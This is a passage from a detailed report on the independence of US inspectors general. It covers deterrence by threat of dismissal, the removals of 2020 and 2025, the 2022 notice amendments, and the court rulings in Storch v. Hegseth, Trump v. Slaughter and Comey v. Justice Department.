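| 10% | 2 | 80% | 32 | No |
| 30% | 6 | 40% | 16 | No |
| 40% | 8 | 20% | 8 | Yes |

An inspector general benefits from burying a finding once the risk of dismissal passes 37.5%. The threat of dismissal alone keeps most IGs quiet, so the agency head doesn't have to dismiss anyone. The threat is credible because the president removed IGs in 2020 and 2025.

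A second source of information can reverse the result. Suppose a whistleblower would tell Congress in 20% of the cases where the IG stays silent. With a 40% risk of dismissal, *p* rises from 20% to 36% and the head's expected loss rises to 14.4, so the head no longer gains by burying the finding.

The penalty *C* matters just as much. If the head's allies control Congress and *C* falls to 12, the head still gains by burying a report even when *p* is 80%, because the expected penalty is only 9.6. Even a brave IG cannot deter an agency head whom Congress will not punish. The same would be true of an AI developer whose auditors reported to a regulator that never acted.

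The example leaves out that dismissing an IG can attract the attention the agency head wanted to avoid, which would make the threat of dismissal less credible.

### When two recipients help

Light's *Monitoring Government* (1993), as Government Executive summarises it, describes two competing ideas of the inspector general's job. In one, the inspector general is a lone wolf who oversees the agency from a distance. In the other, the inspector general is the agency head's strong right arm, who finds wrongdoing but keeps knowledge of it inside the agency.

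The second kind of IG easily becomes timid. Investigators found that NASA's IG, Robert Cobb, had been too friendly with a former head of the agency. *The Politicization of Inspectors General*, a congressional report critical of the Bush administration, accused a health department IG of refusing to investigate whether the Secretary had helped to withhold Medicare cost estimates from Congress. That accusation comes from a partisan source, but it describes the kind of situation in which an IG's duty to report to Congress ought to matter.

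Light argues that an IG may listen to anyone but must decide alone what to examine. He would rule out golf games and intimate lunches with the agency head. George was more relaxed, saying in 2007 that an IG could be sociable with agency leaders without getting too close to the subject of an investigation. Light's rule seems safer. He also applies it to Congress, and the dispute over TIGTA's private meetings suggests why.

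Publishing reports lets an IG also reach the public, which is useful when the agency head and the majority in Congress would both prefer to ignore a finding. A 2019 Brookings book on IGs opens with national headlines about their reports, including one about missing IRS emails.

Reporting to both the agency head and Congress strengthens an IG when both can act on a finding but neither controls the IG's access to records, choice of subjects or wording. The Justice Department's IG had no guaranteed access to records until Congress changed the law. The problem at the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) was simpler, and a public record of what members of Congress had asked for and why the auditors chose their scope would have largely solved it.

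## What happened when presidents removed inspectors general?

A President may remove an IG for almost any reason but must explain the removal to Congress 30 days beforehand, and this requirement is the IG's main protection. Barack Obama and Joe Biden gave that notice. Donald Trump gave it for two removals in 2020, then removed more than a dozen IGs in one night in 2025 without notice.

### The precedents of 1981 and 2009

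Ronald Reagan removed all 15 confirmed and acting IGs on 20 January 1981, the day he took office. He treated them like the political appointees whom new presidents routinely replace. L. H. Fountain, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee that dealt with IGs, and Frank Horton, the senior Republican on its parent committee, warned that this could politicise the job.

The dispute faded after Reagan renominated five of the IGs he had removed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025). But Fountain thought Reagan had done lasting damage by making IGs look like appointees "who expect to be removed with each change in administrations".

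No incoming president did the same for the next 44 years. Leaders of the Senate committee responsible for IGs encouraged this restraint and wrote to the presidents-elect about it in 1988 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2023). But no law required a new president to keep the IGs he inherited.

Congress came close to passing such a law in 2008, when the House version of a reform bill gave Cabinet-level IGs for-cause protection. According to Lawfare's *How to Legally—and Illegally—Fire Inspectors General*, the Senate dropped that protection because IGs disagreed about whether they wanted it. Congress settled for the 30-day notice requirement, which the Senate committee expected to prevent political removals.

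Obama was the first president to use the new procedure. On 11 June 2009 he told Congress that he was removing Gerald Walpin, the IG of the Corporation for National and Community Service, because he no longer had "the fullest confidence" in him. Some members of Congress complained that this reason was too vague. They had a point, since a president could write the same sentence about any IG, and Trump did use the same phrase eleven years later.

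### Five changes in the spring of 2020

In about six weeks Trump moved against five officials who were running IG offices. He used three different methods.

| Official | Position | Date in 2020 | What Trump did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson | Intelligence Community IG, confirmed | 3 April | Gave Congress notice and put him on leave at once |
| Glenn Fine | Defense Department, acting IG | 6 or 7 April (sources differ) | Replaced him with the IG of another agency |
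| Christi Grimm | Health and Human Services, deputy running the office | Early May | Chose a nominee for the vacant post |
| Steve Linick | State Department IG, confirmed | 15 May | Gave Congress notice and put him on leave at once |
| Mitch Behm | Transportation Department, acting IG | 15 May | Replaced him with the head of an agency in the department |

Atkinson was the IG who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint concerning Trump and Ukraine. The White House said he had done "a terrible job" with the complaint, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Protecting the Independence of the Federal Inspector General Offices*. Congress already had the complaint when Atkinson was removed, so removing him could not keep it secret, but it could still punish him and warn other IGs.

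According to an opinion article, Bangor Daily News' *Trump's firing of inspectors general is illegal* (2025), Trump removed Linick at the request of Secretary of State Mike Pompeo while Linick was looking into whether Pompeo had made a department employee run personal errands for him and his wife. Trump mentioned none of this in his letter to Congress and gave only the lack of "fullest confidence" as his reason, as the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2023) notes.

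Whether these two removals followed the law depends on what one thinks the 30 days' notice is for. The New York City Bar Association considered Atkinson's removal a breach, while the Bangor Daily News article accepts that Linick's came with the required notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* quotes the rule in force at the time, which applied when a president "removed" or "transferred" an IG. Putting an IG on leave is neither, so Trump probably complied with the wording. But an IG on leave cannot finish a report, and Congress had little chance to protect work that had already passed to someone else.

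The rule did not cover acting IGs, so Trump did not have to tell Congress why he replaced Fine and Behm. Fine had been about to chair a committee of IGs overseeing pandemic relief spending, but he lost that role when he stopped being an acting IG. His successor at the Defense Department, Sean O'Donnell, was already the EPA's IG.

Behm's successor, Howard Elliott, ran the Transportation Department's pipeline safety agency and kept that job while serving as acting IG. He was therefore in charge of auditing his own agency, and in his other job he worked for the Secretary whose department he was supposed to oversee. House Democrats opened an investigation into the switch.

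Grimm, by contrast, kept her job in 2020. After her office reported shortages of medical supplies and tests, Trump chose someone else for the vacant IG post, but she continued to run the office. *Trump’s Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, a page by the advocacy group American Oversight, nevertheless lists her among the people he fired after that report. Her case explains why press reports count five removals in 2020, while the Congressional Research Service counts two permanent and two acting IGs. She later became the office's confirmed IG, and Trump removed her in 2025.

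### What Congress changed in 2022

In December 2022 Congress amended the Act to stop presidents from repeating what Trump did in 2020. The notice must now contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", so a letter that mentions only a loss of confidence would no longer be enough.

The amendments also limit when a president can put an IG on leave. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must usually give Congress 15 days' notice first. During the 30 days before a removal, the president can put the IG on leave only after making a specific finding that the IG may threaten employees or the government's interests. An IG who has received notice of removal should therefore normally have a month to finish or hand over work.

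A new acting IG must tell Congress within 15 days what projects the office had under way. Congress also extended the notice requirement to the replacement of some acting IGs.

The 30-day notice requirement dates from 2008. Some press accounts, including the Daily Herald's *Trump ousts at least 15 independent inspectors general in late-night purge*, attribute it to the 2022 law, an understandable mistake because that law rewrote the sentence containing the requirement.

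Congress still did not limit the reasons for which a president may remove an IG. It tried to make removal politically harder without forbidding it. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, cites this approach as proof that a polarised Congress can still protect officials. Opponents and journalists can check the specific reasons a president has to write down, and giving a bad reason may embarrass the president more than giving none.

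Biden was the first president to follow the new procedure. On 29 March 2024 he told Congress that he intended to remove Martin Dickman, the IG of the Railroad Retirement Board, and described a misconduct investigation involving him. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and long-standing defender of IGs, replied that the explanation was still inadequate. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024) reports that in May Biden gave notice that he would replace the acting IG of the Commerce Department. The law worked roughly as intended in Dickman's case, because Congress learned more than it had in 2009 or 2020, and did so before he left.

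### The removals of 24 January 2025

Late on Friday 24 January 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House personnel director, Sergio Gor, emailed IGs across the government. He told them that "due to changing priorities" their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", and thanked them for their service. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reprints the two-sentence email.

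One IG first read the email while on the phone with a reporter who had called to ask about it. Agency heads then cut off the IGs' access to government devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Storch v. Hegseth*.

Trump gave Congress no notice. Sending Congress a copy of the email 30 days earlier would still not have satisfied the 2022 law, which requires case-specific reasons, because every recipient got the same wording.

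Sources differ on how many IGs Trump removed. The Daily Herald's report, published the next day, gave "at least 15", and the Associated Press story *Trump fires more than a dozen independent inspectors general at government agencies* (Miller, Tucker and Weissert) gave about 17. The Washington Times (2025) gave 18. A May 2025 report by Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee listed 19.

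The early figures were low because reporters were piecing together private emails. *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump* (Cornett, 2025) traces most of the remaining difference to two offices. The Senate Democrats' 19 includes the IG of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), whom Trump removed in February. It also includes the Treasury, where the White House dismissed Loren Sciurba as IG, although he was the deputy running the office during a vacancy. His office asked the White House what the email meant but got no answer, and he continued in his job.

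Without those two, the list has 17 offices. Hannibal "Mike" Ware led two of them, as IG of the Small Business Administration and acting IG of the Social Security Administration, so by this list 16 people lost an IG's job that night.

Ware, who also chaired CIGIE, replied to Gor the same evening that the emails were not "legally sufficient" to dismiss Senate-confirmed IGs. Several of his colleagues still planned to go to work on Monday.

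### The White House's defence

Trump was wrong to say that removing the inspectors general was "a very common thing to do". The only comparable case was Reagan's, and Reagan rehired five of those he removed. Trump also said, "They're not my people," which Pasternak reasonably treats as a misunderstanding of an inspector general's job.

A harsher White House statement called the IGs "rogue, partisan bureaucrats who have weaponized the justice system", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*. That description fits the facts poorly. The Daily Herald reported that many of those removed were Republicans or Trump appointees. One was Mark Greenblatt of the Interior Department. In 2021 he found that when police cleared protesters from a square near the White House, they did not do it so that Trump could walk to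 a church. Trump publicly thanked him for the finding.

Another was Michael Missal of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whom Obama had appointed. Missal had repeatedly criticised the VA under Biden, including for more than $11 million in bonuses to senior executives. Trump kept Michael Horowitz, also an Obama appointee, at the Justice Department, although Horowitz had issued reports critical of Trump's first administration. These choices do not fit well with an aim of removing partisan Democrats.

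The administration's lawyers offered a more serious defence in court, arguing that Congress cannot restrict the President's power to dismiss these officials. Goldsmith (2025), a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel, thought the removals were probably lawful because the notice requirement was probably unconstitutional. Eight of the IGs sued, and the judge in *Storch v. Hegseth* later called the breach of the Act "obvious" but refused to reinstate them.

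### How Congress responded

Democrats condemned the removals at once. Senator Elizabeth Warren called them a "purge", and on 25 January senior Democrats on House committees wrote to Trump expressing "grave concern".

Grassley was more cautious. He said there might be good reasons for the removals and that Congress needed to know them, but that Trump had not given the notice "that the law demands". He and Richard Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, then wrote to Trump asking for the reasons and the names of the officials who would take over.

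Five IGs returned in 1981 after complaints from both parties, but in 2025 Trump nominated replacements and the Senate began confirming them. One IG staff member told Senate investigators that the removals and Congress's lack of response had shown "that the IG Act doesn't protect us at all".

### Later removals

Trump's January removals did not include Paul Martin, the USAID IG. On 10 February 2025, Martin's office published a five-page notice about $8.2 billion in humanitarian aid that USAID had committed but not yet paid out. The office warned that staff cuts and a funding freeze had weakened the checks on who received the money. Trump removed Martin the next day, less than three weeks after the January removals, and gave no reason.

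This removal looks more like retaliation than anything that happened in January, because it came the day after the notice. The administration was dismantling USAID and might have removed its IG eventually, but that doesn't explain the timing.

Two other cases followed disputes over access to records:

- On 23 May 2025 René Rocque, the acting IG of the Education Department, told House committees that the department was denying and delaying her office's requests for information about its staff cuts. Trump replaced her on 4 June.
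- In early November 2025 Trump removed Joe Allen, the acting IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The agency's director had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud, and Allen had shared information about those allegations with prosecutors. According to press reports that Pasternak cites, Allen was preparing to tell Congress that the agency would not cooperate with his office.

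Rocque's warning reached Congress before she lost her position, but Allen apparently never got to send his. The 30-day notice matters most in cases like Allen's, because it would give the IG time to write to Congress.

In October 2025 Trump also removed Parisa Salehi, the IG of the Export-Import Bank, without proper notice to Congress, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency*. The judge had found just weeks earlier that the January removals broke the law. By March 2026 Pasternak had counted at least 21 removals since the start of Trump's second term, including replacements of acting IGs.

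### Who replaced them

In 2025 Trump sent the Senate nine nominees for IG posts, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, a page by CREW, which campaigns on government ethics. Six of eight new IGs had held political or policy jobs under Trump, according to a Government Executive count cited by Pasternak.

At least three had worked for the person they now oversee:

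- Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the VA Secretary, Doug Collins, until July 2025. She became the VA's IG in August.
- Christopher Fox was a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, the DNI, before he became the Intelligence Community's IG in October 2025. He therefore inherited the whistleblower complaint against his former boss.
- John Walk advised the Secretary of Agriculture until he became that department's IG in January 2026. He had been a White House lawyer in Trump's first term.

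The new IG at the Labor Department, Anthony D'Esposito, is a former Republican congressman. A White House spokeswoman described Trump's nominees as "highly-qualified and accomplished individuals". That may be true, and Mason in particular had long experience of the VA, but an IG who recently advised the Secretary has a conflict of interest, because she may have to audit decisions she helped to make.

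Some of the new leaders openly favour a closer relationship with their departments. Brian Harrison, the acting IG at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and a career official, told staff that Congress wanted IGs to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (2026), an investigation by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, includes a recording of his remarks. His view has some historical support, as Light found the same idea in the early debates about the job. But Harrison also said that an IG's independence is "intended to lessen friction", which is hard to reconcile with a law that forbids the Secretary to stop an audit.

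The administration has also placed political allies in lower positions in IG offices. In August 2026, Common Dreams' *"A Fake and Fraudulent Watchdog"* relayed reports that Dennis Kirk, who co-wrote a chapter of the conservative policy plan Project 2025, had joined the Interior Department's IG office. The office declined to comment.

### How 2025 differed from 2020

In 2020 Trump formally complied with the notice requirement. He wrote to Congress about the two confirmed IGs he removed, gave a nominal reason, and put them on leave so that they were out immediately. He made his other changes that year in ways the rule did not cover, but in 2025 he ignored it.

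The 2022 amendments may help to explain the change. They closed the loopholes of 2020 and made compliance much more burdensome. To comply in January 2025, the White House would have had to write separate reasons for each IG, then either leave them all in office for a month with full access to records or find that each was a threat. The Act set no penalty for a president who didn't comply, and the amendments protected no one in 2025. Perhaps Trump would have ignored the weaker 2008 version too, since he wanted so many people gone in one night.

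The January 2025 removals were also less selective. Atkinson and Linick had each handled an allegation about a powerful person, so Congress had an obvious motive to investigate. In 2025 Trump removed nearly every Cabinet department's IG at once, which makes it much harder to connect any one removal to a particular inquiry.

### What happened to the unfinished work

Removing an IG doesn't close the office's cases. Deputies and career staff keep the files, and all 19 offices on the Senate Democrats' list told the committee their work was continuing.

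American Oversight notes that several of the removed IGs' offices had examined companies owned by Elon Musk, then a close ally of Trump. In late 2024, the Defense Department's IG began reviewing SpaceX's compliance with rules on protecting state secrets, and USAID's IG had been looking at Starlink terminals sent to Ukraine. This overlap is weak evidence of a motive for the January removals, because Musk's companies deal with so many agencies that anyone who removed nearly all the Cabinet IGs would have removed some whose offices had investigated those companies. The overlap also doesn't show that any of these inquiries stopped.

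The evidence about what some successors did is better. At the Labor Department, D'Esposito dismissed the career official in charge of investigations soon after he arrived, according to two people who spoke to NOTUS. That official had been leading an inquiry into whether the Secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, had an inappropriate relationship with a staff member. Chavez-DeRemer has since left office, but as of August 2026 the IG had not published a report. D'Esposito's office did not respond to NOTUS, so the reason for the delay is unknown.

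At the VA, Mason cut entire sections from a report before publication, according to drafts that NOTUS obtained. The sections described how the loss of primary care doctors was affecting the health system. Mason told staff that the subject was outside the report's scope, but employees said the problem had come up during their work and belonged in the report.

Mason confirmed some of the other changes. Her office no longer issues early public alerts about especially serious problems. Collins's office had called the alerts a distraction, and Mason adopted the department's complaint. Her office also no longer offers to brief Congress a week before publishing a report. She says that she makes the final decisions alone and remains independent, but Congress now hears about some problems later than it did under Missal.

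The effect across the government is harder to measure. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compares the work of Cabinet departments' IG offices from October 2025 to March 2026 with their average for 2020 to 2024. The average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports.

Trump's removal of the IGs is only one possible cause. The average office had also lost 19% of its staff since December 2024. The three with the deepest staff cuts had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

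| IG office | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| HUD | −25% | −59% |

The Treasury is the most useful of the three cases because investigative output at its IG office fell by more than half, even though it had no IG for Trump to remove in January 2025. The office also ended an audit of pandemic programmes in December 2025, partly for lack of resources, according to The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026). Staff cuts are a more likely explanation than removal for the Treasury's decline.

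A 43-day government shutdown in October and November 2025 further distorts the figures. It took up almost a quarter of the half-year that the Partnership measured. If every office had stopped work completely, the shutdown alone could have caused a fall of about a quarter. Some offices kept working, so it probably explains only part of the decline.

The two Cabinet IGs whom Trump spared do not make a good comparison group, because an IG can keep the job and still be unable to do much of it. The Homeland Security IG, Joseph Cuffari, told Congress in March 2026 that his department had "systematically obstructed" his office, and had revoked or denied its access to at least eight databases. He was, however, still in office to report the obstruction.

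The removals may have deterred staff from writing some reports, which is the hardest effect to measure. Employees of several offices told Senate investigators and NOTUS that they were afraid to criticise their agencies. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously, and the Senate investigators worked for Democrats, so the accounts may not be typical. But the fear is plausible, and staff at offices other than Martin's mentioned what had happened to him.

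Under the 2022 law, each acting IG who took over in 2025 had to send Congress a list of the office's projects within 15 days. Where those lists exist, committees could find out more by comparing them with what each office later published and asking about any projects that are missing.

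## How far can the law protect an overseer from the person it oversees?

Congress can protect an overseer in three ways. It can grant tenure, which limits the grounds for removal. It can allow removal for any reason but make it harder, usually by requiring notice and an explanation. Or it can provide a remedy afterwards, such as back pay. For most IGs, Congress relied on a notice requirement. Eight of the IGs whom Trump removed in January 2025 sued to enforce that requirement, and while their case was pending, the Supreme Court sharply reduced Congress's power to grant tenure.

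### What the eight inspectors general claimed

The eight had led the IG offices of the Small Business Administration and the Departments of Agriculture, Defense, Education, Health and Human Services, Labor, State and Veterans Affairs. They sued on 12 February 2025 in *Storch v. Hegseth*, named after Robert Storch, the Defense Department's IG, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense.

Their lawyers alleged in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Waxman, Ogden, Volchok and colleagues, 2025) that Trump had breached the IG Act by not telling Congress 30 days before the removals and by not giving detailed reasons specific to each IG. The lawyers concluded that the removals had no legal effect and that the eight still held office. Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's IG, acted on that view and went to work as usual the following Monday.

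In their complaint, the IGs accepted that a President may remove an IG for reasons that do not amount to "cause". They argued only that he had to follow the procedure first. They asked the court to declare that they were still the lawful IGs, to stop the agency heads from obstructing them, and to award back pay.

The government first argued from the wording of the Act. One sentence lets the President remove an IG, and the next requires him to send Congress his reasons at least 30 days before the removal. Law360's *Storch et al v. Hegseth et al* (2025) reports the government's position that the law does not make a President wait 30 days after notifying Congress. On this reading, the second sentence creates a duty to Congress but does not limit the removal power, so a removal without notice still takes effect.

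The government's reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because if the notice must arrive 30 days before the removal, the removal must come at least 30 days after the notice. In the government's favour, Congress never wrote that a removal without notice is void. So even when the breach is clear, a court must still decide what to do about it, and the IGs lost on that question.

The government also argued that the Constitution bars Congress from restricting these removals at all. The State of Florida (2025) and 19 other states filed a brief supporting the government. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and 28 of his colleagues filed one supporting the IGs.

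### Why the judge did not reinstate them

Judge Ana Reyes turned down the IGs' request for emergency relief on 14 February 2025, the day they made it. She held a full hearing in March and ruled on 24 September.

To get an injunction, the IGs had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later repair. Reyes called Trump's breach of the Act "obvious". But she held that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, even if the notice requirement is constitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She added that if she reinstated the IGs, Trump could notify Congress and remove them again a month later. Government Executive quotes her describing the missing notice as "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

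The word "obvious" makes her ruling sound more final than it was. Reyes did not decide the merits or the claim for back pay. The Supreme Court was about to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, on the President's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and its decision might invalidate the notice requirement. Law & Crime quotes her view that the precedents limiting removal were "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice". AP's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025) was therefore right to report only that Trump had "likely" broken the law.

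Her reasoning follows the usual test, which looks at harm to the people suing. But the notice requirement mainly protects Congress. Waxman and colleagues explain in the complaint that it gives members of Congress a chance to talk the President out of a removal. Back pay can't restore that chance, but Congress, which lost it, was not a party to the case.

The point that the President could remove a reinstated official again would also defeat almost any request to enforce a notice rule, because such a rule delays removal but cannot prevent it. At the March hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Reyes worried that Trump could put reinstated IGs on leave immediately. But the limits on leave that Congress added in 2022 would normally have prevented that, and thirty days of work would have been enough to finish a report or brief a committee.

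Still, by September reinstatement would have been awkward. CBS News reported that Trump had nominated new IGs for five of the eight agencies and that the Senate had confirmed one of them. The eight fired IGs would have returned for perhaps a month to offices that other people had been running for eight months. The court's own pace caused some of this awkwardness. The IGs had asked Reyes in June to rule quickly because the nomination for the VA post was moving forward, but she did not rule until almost six months after the hearing.

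The case resumed after the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. On 20 July, Reyes told both sides that by 3 August they must request a conference for the week of 24 August, to be held before motions asking her to decide the case without a trial. She had not yet ruled by then on back pay or on whether the notice requirement is constitutional.

### How the Supreme Court reached *Slaughter*

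The Constitution specifies how officers are appointed but, apart from impeachment, not who may remove them. The Supreme Court has spent a century working out the answer. Much of what follows comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the President could remove a postmaster. The Court treated removal as part of the executive power that Article II of the Constitution gives the President.

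Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court made a large exception by letting Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal without cause. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", not executive. Congress built dozens of independent commissions on that theory.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot keep the power to remove an official who executes the law. The case arose because a deficit-reduction law had given the job of determining automatic spending cuts to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, whom Congress could remove. *Bowsher* therefore rules out protecting IGs from a President by letting only Congress remove them.

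In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a court-appointed prosecutor who investigated senior officials. The counsel was an "inferior officer", meaning one supervised by a more senior official below the President. The Court also remarked that the FTC would by then count as at least partly executive, which weakened the theory behind *Humphrey's*.

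In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court struck down the for-cause removal protection of the single director who ran a consumer-protection agency. It recognised only two exceptions to removal at will, one for expert commissions that wield no substantial executive power and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority.

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court then abolished the exception for commissions by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single President, so anyone who uses that power must answer to him, and he must be able to remove them at will. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. The majority considered all three functions executive and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

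In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that independent commissions date back to 1887. She also objected to the exception the Court made the same day in *Trump v. Cook*, which upheld for-cause protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". IGs would struggle to claim a similar tradition, since Congress created most of their posts in 1978 or later and gave almost none of them tenure.

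### Do inspectors general wield executive power?

*Slaughter* says nothing directly about IGs. Its effect on them depends partly on whether their work is executive.

The best case for the government comes from Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department's IG, whom Trump removed on the same night as the eight IGs who sued. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025) argues that IGs do far more than audit their own agencies. They subpoena private companies, and their agents carry guns, search homes under warrants and make arrests. IGs have investigated Boeing, Toyota and Pfizer. In fiscal year 2024 the health department's IG alone referred 2,754 matters to prosecutors.

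Waxman and colleagues answer that IGs don't make policy or prosecute anyone. IGs refer suspected crimes to the Attorney General and can only recommend changes to their agencies. Unlike the FTC, they don't issue regulations or judge cases.

The government has the stronger argument for IGs as they are now. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority in *Slaughter* wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A subpoena to a defence contractor seems to fit that description, and an arrest certainly does. The IGs' lawyers also weakened their case by stressing in the complaint that their clients oversaw more than $5 trillion in annual spending, which Soskin then cited as evidence of sweeping power.

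An office that only audited its own agency, with no armed agents and no power over outsiders, would have a stronger argument that it does not exercise executive power. But even that office might not be protected, because the majority started from the premise that all power inside the executive branch belongs to the President, and it declined to define the limits of executive power.

### Principal or inferior officers?

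A principal officer answers only to the President. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect a principal officer who wields executive power from removal, except at the Federal Reserve. Inferior officers may still have some protection under *Morrison*, so how far Congress can protect IGs depends heavily on which kind of officer they are.

Soskin cites three questions the Supreme Court has used to identify an officer's superior: whether another official directs the officer's policy, whether another official has to approve the officer's final decisions, and whether anyone except the President can remove the officer. For a Cabinet department's IG, the answers are mostly no. The Secretary can't stop most audits, nobody approves the IG's reports, and only the President can remove the IG.

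The IGs' own conduct supports the same conclusion. On the morning of 24 January 2025, hours before the removals, many IGs met to discuss Trump's new orders on office attendance and diversity programmes. Soskin, who was there, recalls that most of them planned to carry out the orders independently of their agencies and report directly to the White House.

The IGs' lawyers relied on the agency head's "general supervision" of the IG. In one motion they went further and classed IGs as federal employees, who rank below officers. Soskin is right to reject that, because ordinary employees don't issue subpoenas in their own name. IGs are more plausibly inferior officers, because the agency head decides what happens to every recommendation and several Secretaries can halt sensitive audits. The independent counsel in *Morrison* also had great freedom and was still an inferior officer. But the Attorney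 General could remove the independent counsel for cause, whereas no Secretary can remove a Cabinet IG.

Each time Congress frees an IG from the Secretary's control, it makes the IG look more like a principal officer, whom the President must be able to remove at will. Congress may therefore lose the ability to protect an IG from removal by the President if it makes the IG independent of the Secretary.

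IGs appointed by agency heads have a stronger claim to protection from removal, though perhaps not strong enough. The Constitution lets department heads appoint inferior officers but not principal ones, so these IGs can't be principal officers if their appointments are valid. But in *Seila Law*, the Supreme Court described the exception for inferior officers as covering only those without policymaking or administrative authority, and an IG who hires and manages a large staff arguably has administrative authority.

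### Is a duty to give notice a limit on removal?

If IGs are principal officers and wield executive power, Congress can't give them tenure. But Congress never gave tenure to the eight who sued. It only required the President to wait 30 days and give his reasons before removing them.

The IGs' strongest argument is that the President keeps the final decision on removal. He can remove an IG for a bad reason, or over the objection of every member of Congress. Unlike the law in *Myers*, which gave the Senate a veto, the notice requirement lets no one block a removal. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers, but the parallel is only partial because the notice requirement governs the President's own power.

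On the other side, 30 days is a long time to keep an official whom the President no longer trusts, especially one with armed agents and access to every file. If the Constitution guarantees removal at will, it is hard to see why Congress may suspend that right for a month but not for a year. Soskin also relies on *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 case on presidential immunity, in which the Court wrote that the President's power to remove executive officers he has appointed "may not be regulated by Congress". A compulsory delay surely regulates that power, even though it doesn't prohibit removal.

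The duty to wait and the duty to explain should be judged separately. The delay interferes with the removal itself, and after *Slaughter* it is probably the more vulnerable of the two. The Office of Legal Counsel also objected to the duty to explain in 1977, but a President who can remove an IG today and explain next week loses very little power. If the courts strike down the delay, Congress could keep most of the political pressure on the President by requiring detailed reasons within a few days after a removal. IGs would still lose the month's delay, which is the part that might have helped Joe Allen.

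Even before *Slaughter*, Goldsmith doubted the notice requirement, but he thought Congress could constitutionally limit whom the President chooses to replace an IG. He expected the survival of independent IGs to depend less on such rules than on whether Congress stood up for them, and he was not hopeful that it would.

### What the Comey ruling adds

The Supreme Court left the question of inferior officers undecided, and lower courts have begun to address it. On 26 October 2026, Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled for Maurene Comey, a prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed in July 2025. She alleged that she was dismissed because she is the daughter of James Comey, a former FBI director and prominent critic of Trump.

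Comey was an Assistant United States Attorney, a post that the Attorney General fills. Under the Civil Service Reform Act, the government can remove these prosecutors only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and a chance to respond. Comey got neither, and her dismissal email gave no reason other than Article II of the Constitution.

The government argued that Congress can't restrict the removal of federal prosecutors, because prosecution is at the core of the President's power. Furman (2026) disagreed in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, relying on nearly two centuries of Supreme Court precedent that Congress may generally restrict the removal of inferior officers. He added that only the Supreme Court, not a lower court, could treat that precedent as no longer valid. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to Lucas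 (2026) in *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI*.

If Congress can protect a prosecutor, who brings criminal charges, it should also be able to protect an IG, who can only refer cases to prosecutors. But the precedents mainly concern inferior officers appointed by a department head, so the ruling is most useful to the IGs of smaller agencies. It is less useful to the eight IGs in *Storch*, because the President appointed them with the Senate's consent and Congress gave them no for-cause protection.

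Comey also avoided a procedural obstacle. Dismissed civil servants must usually take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an administrative body, and then to the Federal Circuit, a specialised appeals court. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* explains that Furman heard her case because the government had dismissed her under the Constitution rather than civil-service law. *Jackler*, a Federal Circuit case about the dismissal of an immigration judge, raises the same question through the usual route. If the Federal Circuit and the court that hears the Comey appeal disagree, the Supreme Court will probably have to settle whether Congress can still protect inferior officers.

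### Which protections are left

| Protection | Who has it | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure for principal officers | FTC commissioners, until *Slaughter* | Probably gone wherever they wield executive power, except at the Federal Reserve |
| Tenure for inferior officers | Federal prosecutors; the Postal Service's IG | Upheld for a prosecutor in *Comey*, subject to appeal |
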